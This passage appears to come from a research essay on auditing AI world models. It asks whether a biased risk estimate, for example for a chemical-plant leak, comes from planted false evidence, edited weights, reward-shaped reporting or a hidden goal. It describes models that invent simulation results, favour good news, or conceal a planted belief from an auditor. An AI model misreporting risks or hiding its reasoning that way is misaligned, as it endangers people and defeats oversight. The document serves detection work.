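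Training can narrow the gap. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights and learn a user's preferences from earlier choices. The original Gemma 2 9B agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time. A version trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were sometimes wrong about the user, agreed 84% of the time, and probes recovered more accurate beliefs about the user from that version's activations. The order of the evidence did not affect either trained version, which is consistent with Bayes' rule.

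Language models came closest to exact conditioning on a task in which the prompt gave every number. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave the models the prior probability of each, the chances of each experimental result, and up to six results. Without reasoning, five open models were far from the correct posteriors. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the three models that supported it were nearly exact, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. Given a false experimental result, one of these models should shift its answers almost exactly as the theory of conditioning predicts.

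In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly. But models that couldn't run code sometimes invented simulation results and used them as evidence for their conclusions. When Gemini could use Python, it wrote and ran the simulation, and its posteriors came close to the correct ones.

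## What a bias reveals about its source

Someone who finds that a world model underestimates the chance of a leak will want to know why. The model may hold a false belief, but an edit to its weights, a rough approximation or a goal picked up in training could also be responsible. The limits on conditioning support an argument that can shorten this list:

1. A reference model gives the probabilities P that the suspect model ought to give.
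2. The suspect's answers Q differ from P in some particular way.
3. No invented evidence of the kind under consideration could turn P into Q.
4. So something other than conditioning helped to produce Q.

The argument is valid, but it establishes only that false evidence can't be the whole explanation. Every other candidate remains possible. The premises also need separate support, and a reference model is usually the hardest thing to obtain.

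### Where a reference model might come from

Any coherent set of answers could be someone's honest prior. A model that puts the probability of a defective seal at 1.2% may have conditioned on an inspection that never happened, or it may have learned from plants whose supplier makes better seals. Its answers about seals, leaks and alarms are the same either way. Coherent answers don't even have to be sensible. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

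An exact calculation is the most trustworthy reference, but it is available only in small test worlds, such as the chemical plant or the set of Wikidata facts that Hase and colleagues used. Even there, it is exact only relative to the prior its designers chose. Hase and colleagues illustrate this dependence on the prior with an old puzzle about ravens. A green apple is, strictly speaking, evidence that all ravens are black, because it is neither black nor a raven. If every raven so far was black, the apple proves the claim when it is the last unseen object in the world, but is almost no evidence when billions of objects remain unseen. Two reasoners with different background beliefs can therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same apple. Hase and colleagues recommend checking a model's background beliefs before blaming a surprising conclusion on faulty updating.

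A second, independently trained model can answer questions about the whole world. But two models that learned from much the same text may share an error, and comparing them will not reveal it. Bengio and colleagues list several ways in which even an honest posterior can be wrong, including too little data and a bad prior, and they do not rule out that someone has engineered the data. A second Predictor with the same prior and data would have all of these faults too.

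Disagreement between the two models doesn't by itself show which one is distorted. If the average of their probabilities is the prior, neither model gives any state more than twice its prior probability. By the theorem on bounded ratios, conditioning on evidence with a probability of one half could therefore have produced either model from that prior. This is true even if one model is certain of a leak and the other is certain that there is none. Huttegger uses such a pair to show that two sets of beliefs can share a prior although neither could have come from the other. A zero in the reference model is thus a strict test only if the reference model hasn't been conditioned on evidence that the suspect model didn't receive.

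A copy of the model saved before the suspected tampering is often a better comparison, because it has the same quirks. It doesn't help if the original training introduced the distortion.

An auditor can avoid relying on another model by asking questions whose outcomes are already known. Each outcome shows what happened but not what probability the suspect should have given, so the auditor needs many questions. The suspect's training data may also include the answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns between August and December 2025 because GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, came out just before that period. Several of their other models had training data from after it, so memory may have improved those models' accuracy. New questions avoid this problem but take time to resolve. One set of forecasting questions, released by Paleka and colleagues, resolves in 2028.

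### Incoherence needs no reference

Conditioning a coherent prior on any single event gives coherent answers. If a suspect's answers contradict one another, an auditor can therefore rule out this source without using the reference model.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in fifteen language models. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of fourteen events the next day. The events were four ranges the return could fall in and combinations of those ranges. A linear program then searched for the set of bets, with stakes totaling one dollar, that would guarantee the largest profit at the model's stated odds. This profit is also the smallest margin of error within which a coherent forecast could match every answer.

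In one case, a model assigned a probability of 40.00% to a return up to one standard deviation below zero, 38.33% to a return up to one standard deviation above zero, and 81.67% to a return in either range. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Spread over three bets, the difference guarantees a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

All fifteen models were incoherent on average. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), and Paleka and colleagues also found that consistency scores correlate with accuracy measured after the outcomes are known. So incoherence is often just a sign of a weak forecaster.

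Measured incoherence also depends on how the auditor asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence, and the worst raised it about tenfold. One of the two most damaging notes was a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Putting all fourteen questions in one prompt left little incoherence beyond rounding. Averaging five repeated answers helped only slightly, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Adding questions to the list can never lower the guaranteed profit, so a suspect given a longer list than the reference model will tend to look worse.

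Tests of how beliefs change over time are sensitive to similar choices. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports an experiment in which language models saw 50 coin-like outcomes and then generated more. Most models roughly obeyed the averaging rule over the next 25 outcomes but clearly departed from it over the next 100.

To support the second premise, an auditor should therefore ask the suspect and the reference the same questions in the same way, and repeat the comparison with different wording.

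### Six signs and what else could cause them

The table lists the signs in rough order of how much each counts against conditioning. The order does not indicate how strongly a sign points to a goal.

| Sign | What it rules out | What else would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The answers violate the probability axioms | Conditioning a coherent prior on any one event | Approximation error, edited weights, evidence invented for each question, reporting shaped by reward |
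| Positive probability where the prior has exactly zero | Conditioning on any event with positive probability | A different prior, a hypothesis missing from the reference model, edited weights |
| An effect that no theory in the prior contains | The same, including evidence about mechanisms | A missing hypothesis, a different prior, edited weights |
| Belief moves the same way after every possible reading | Conditioning on one fixed event, if the model expects only those readings | Evidence invented for each reading, a reading that the model expects but that never comes, approximation error, reporting shaped by reward |
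| A changed conditional probability outside the evidence partition | Evidence that bears only on that partition | Evidence about finer distinctions, a different prior, edited weights |
| A very large density ratio | Evidence that was likely beforehand | A deliberately chosen falsehood, a different prior, approximation error on rare events |

A hypothesis missing from the reference model can make a well-informed suspect look guilty. Suppose a new sealant stops leaks in worn seals but does nothing for sound ones, so that treated worn seals leak less than sound seals do. A reference model with no theory of this effect gives it zero probability, while a suspect with information about the sealant gives it some. Comparing several reference models may not help. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that a Bayesian agent has to start with a prior that covers every alternative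 it could ever consider, and that weighing existing models against each other does not solve the problem of finding faults in them.

A sensible reasoner may deliberately go beyond conditioning. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a model by Ortoleva in which a person follows Bayes' rule after events she anticipated but reconsiders her prior after a sufficiently unlikely one. An auditor could mistake such a revision for tampering.

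The sign in the fourth row depends on which readings the suspect expects. Under Bohren and Hauser's condition, belief can't move toward the same state after every signal, but the condition assumes that the reasoner expects only signals that can really occur. Molavi (2021) drops this assumption in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*. Without it, if the prior gives positive probability to each of finitely many states, every pattern of later beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule under some wrong idea of how signals arise.

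To see how this works, take the suspect whose probability of a leak starts at 6.8% and falls to 5% after an alarm and 0.5% after silence. Weighted by the alarm's true frequency, the two later figures average 0.99%. Now suppose the model believes that plants also have a siren, which sounds only when there is a leak, and that it expects the siren with probability 5.9%. Then

0.941 × 0.99% + 0.059 × 100% = 6.8%,

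and the averaging rule holds. No real plant has a siren, so the model never hears one, and every reading reassures it a little. One fixed false belief has produced the pattern that seemed to rule out fixed false beliefs. The auditor can test this explanation by asking the model how likely the siren is.

Ordinary models' opinions also often shift in ways an observer can predict. He et al. found such shifts even when the system prompt encouraged the model to challenge its first opinion.

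A large density ratio is the weakest sign because it usually comes from rare events, whose probabilities models estimate badly. If the reference model gives an accident a probability of one in a million and the suspect model gives it one in 10,000, the ratio is 100, so any evidence that caused the change would have had a probability of at most 1% under the reference model. But both models' probabilities for the accident round to 0%.

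### Three suspect models of the plant

Three suspect models each put the probability of a leak below the operators' 5% threshold, but in different ways. The reference model is the exact calculation.

| | Reference | Suspect A | Suspect B | Suspect C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal is defective | 10% | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Leak, if defective | 50% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Leak, if sound | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
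| Leak overall | 6.8% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Largest density ratio | – | 1.07 | 1.8 | None exists |
| Highest possible probability of the evidence | – | 94% | 56% | – |

For Suspect A, the density ratio is 0.4 for every state with a defective seal and 1.07 for every state with a sound one. The ratio doesn't depend on whether the plant leaks, so evidence about the seal alone could produce it. For example, a false report that reaches every plant with a sound seal and three in eight of those with a defective one would have this effect. The third premise therefore fails, and the auditor can't conclude that anything besides conditioning caused the bias. The auditor also can't conclude that the model conditioned on a falsehood, since honest data from a better supplier would lead to the same answers.

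In **Suspect B**, someone seems to have rewritten how defective seals leak. B's answers match the earlier distortion that changed only the leak rate of defective seals and had a largest density ratio of 1.8. If the only evidence anyone could have planted was an inspection report about the seal, the change in that rate rules out a planted report as the source. If any event can count as evidence, less than one bit of it is enough to produce the distortion.

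More questions can narrow down the source of a bias. Suppose whether a plant would leak with a given seal depends on lasting features of its pipework, and the prior assigns a 1% probability to a law under which defective seals everywhere leak only 10% of the time. The auditor asks what would happen if an engineer fitted a defective seal in this plant, then asks about defective seals at a different plant.

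| What the false evidence is about | Its highest possible probability | Leak, if an engineer fits a defective seal here | Leak, if the seal at another plant is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| This plant's seal and leak together | 56% | 46% | 50% |
| This plant's pipework | 56% | 10% | 50% |
| The law for all defective seals | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The top row gives 46% for the same reason the earlier all-clear gave 46.8%. Most of the plants still in the count have sound seals, and the evidence doesn't bear on how those plants would behave with defective seals.

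If B answers 10% to both questions, any planted falsehood must have been fairly improbable. If the reference model also gives no weight to the 10% law, then getting the same result for 100 defective seals would take at least 53 bits of evidence, and an edit to the weights becomes a much better explanation. So the same four answers can lead to different conclusions, depending on the answers to two further questions and on the prior.

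No probability distribution fits Suspect C's answers, so there is no density ratio to calculate. Its other answers imply a 6.8% chance of a leak, but its direct answer is 3%, and three bets against it guarantee a profit of 1.3 cents per dollar. Conditioning on a single event cannot explain this inconsistency. The model may have conditioned on an all-clear only when asked directly about leaks, someone may have edited that one answer, or the model may be inaccurate.

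How suspicious this is depends on how often untampered models do the same. If a fraction f of untampered cases show a sign, then seeing it multiplies the odds of tampering by at most 1/f, even if tampering always produces the sign. With GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar found a guaranteed profit of at least one cent on 6 of 100 stock-days, so the sign could multiply the odds by up to 17. For a model like Mistral Small 3.2, whose guaranteed profit averaged 20 cents, the factor is probably close to one. The comparison is rough because their lists had fourteen events and C's has three. The auditor would do better to compare C with a saved copy of itself.

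### A violation does not show a goal

A network that honestly approximates a posterior will sometimes violate constraints that the exact posterior satisfies. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by calling a Predictor honest if its answers don't depend on the effects those answers will have, even if limited computing power makes some of them wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that a correct standard may not exist for ordinary questions, and they test only whether a model's successive predictions agree with one another.

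Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for a statistical signature of intention rather than for broken rules. Intention is hard to establish, they argue, but it reliably produces an outcome that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. On this view, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If a suspect model's answers about leaks are too low as often as they are too high, its errors won't keep a dangerous plant running for long, but if they are too low at every plant where a correct answer would trigger a shutdown, something is coordinating them.

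But a false belief can coordinate errors too. The fictitious clinical finding in the chatbot example lowers 10,000 risk estimates at once, even if the model has no goals. To distinguish a false belief from a goal, an auditor could vary how the harm would happen. A false belief that seals are sound lowers the estimated risk at plants where a bad seal is the danger, but not at a plant with a cracked valve. A model with the goal of keeping plants running has a reason to underestimate both risks and to exaggerate the dangers of a shutdown.

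This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a broad enough falsehood, such as a report that no plant will leak this year, also applies to the plant with the cracked valve.

### A clean result does not show honesty

Conditioning can account for almost any set of answers to a finite list of questions, so it is a mistake to trust a suspect model just because conditioning could account for all its answers. Huttegger treats the existence of suitable evidence as necessary but not sufficient for rational learning, because the events in the larger probability space may be mathematical artifacts with no meaning as evidence.

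A model shaped by reward can give the same answers as one that conditions on invented evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Suppose such training has taught a model to favour good news by counting every state with a leak at one-ninth of its proper weight and rescaling the rest. It gives a leak a probability of 0.8% at first and 12.7% after an alarm. A model that conditions on the false all-clear gives exactly these answers, and the two models match on every other answer too. The reward-trained model has no false belief about any message, but nobody can tell the two apart by asking about seals, leaks and alarms.

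By the theorem on bounded ratios, a model can pass in the same way with any other coherent answers that assign zero probability wherever the prior does, even if it has not identified an event that would justify them. Molavi reaches a similar conclusion in economics, that almost any non-Bayesian rule for updating beliefs looks the same from outside as Bayes' rule applied with a mistaken model of the signals.

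Some questions narrow the possible sources of a bias more than others. Conditioning can't turn a thin-tailed prior into a heavy-tailed one for a quantity with no upper limit, such as the number of accidents in a year. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that a wrong model of the signals can't do so either. Forecasts also narrow the possibilities, since by Bohren and Hauser's result an updating rule and a forecast together fit at most one wrong model. A suspect that has to predict its response to an alarm before receiving one therefore has much less freedom in how it responds afterwards.

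Longer lists of questions make imitation harder but not impossible. Someone who can plant any event at all can still produce an imitation that requires 50 bits of evidence, but a false belief that improbable would be surprising if it arose by accident.

### Asking about the evidence, and checking what happened

A model that conditions on E gives E a probability of 1. If the auditor can guess what E is, a single question can therefore expose the falsehood, even when all the model's answers are coherent. For example, the distorted plant model assigns a probability of 1 to the seal having passed an inspection, but according to the plant's records, nobody inspected it.

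The density ratio helps with the guess. If it depends only on the condition of the seal, the auditor can ask about inspections, purchase records and anything else that would provide evidence about seals. If the false belief is about how signals arise, Bohren and Hauser's formula reconstructs it. For the underreacting reasoner discussed earlier, the formula gave the belief that the alarm sounds in only 50% of leaking plants, and the auditor can ask the model about that figure directly.

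Questions closely related to the invented evidence E can be enough to reveal the source of a bias. Suppose only one plant in ten is inspected in a given year, regardless of the state of its seal. Before conditioning, the report "inspection passed" had a probability of 8.2%, or a surprisal of 3.6 bits. Evidence with a surprisal of 0.13 bits could have had the same effect on the model's beliefs about the seal. Most of the difference shows up in answers about the inspection. Conditioning on the report raises the model's probability that an inspector visited from 10% to 100%, and also raises its probability that someone paid an inspector's invoice.

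Could a model hide E by giving a normal answer when someone asks about it? Go back to the case in which every plant gets an inspection, and the reference model gives a pass a probability of 82%. Suppose the distorted model also answers 82%, while keeping its probability of a leak at 2.6%. The auditor then asks how likely a leak is if the seal failed its inspection. The correct figure is 26%, because half of the seals that fail are defective. If the model gives that figure, its answers imply an overall probability of

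0.82 × 2.6% + 0.18 × 26% = 6.8%,

which contradicts its 2.6%. To stay coherent it has to lower the 26% as well, and then it has to explain why a failed inspection is such weak evidence of a leak. Each concealment changes another answer that the auditor can check.

Real language models may contradict themselves without intending to conceal anything. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the law when asked to criticise it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't rely on something. Bengio and colleagues design their Predictor to state the hidden factors behind its estimates in ordinary language, which would give an auditor more to question. They concede that some internal representations may not be expressible as statements. The good-news model above has no E for an auditor to ask about.

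Suppose the model invents the same inspection report for every plant. An auditor can check its predictions against what is found at real plants without guessing E. The table shows how many plants it takes, on average, for the results to favour the reference model by 100 to 1.

| What the auditor checks | Reference model | Distorted model | Plants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the seal is defective | 10% | 1.2% | About 36 |
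| Whether the plant leaks | 6.8% | 2.6% | About 190 |
| Whether the alarm sounds | 10.8% | 7.2% | About 550 |

Checking the seals is about five times as efficient as waiting for leaks, because the false report is about the seals and its effect weakens further downstream. It is also safer, because an auditor testing for a serious harm would not want to collect 190 cases in which it could occur. The auditor should instead look for harmless facts closer to the suspected falsehood.

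Outcomes reveal little about a falsehood that concerns only one plant. If that plant does not leak, the odds shift by less than 5%, toward the distorted model. The operators would need to open the seal, and even finding it sound would not prove anything.

A failed prediction also doesn't show what caused the error. A model that learned from real data on plants with better seals would predict that 1.2% of seals here are defective, and it would fail the same checks after about 36 plants. But it would assign a 10% probability to an inspector having visited this year, while the model with the invented report assigns 100%.
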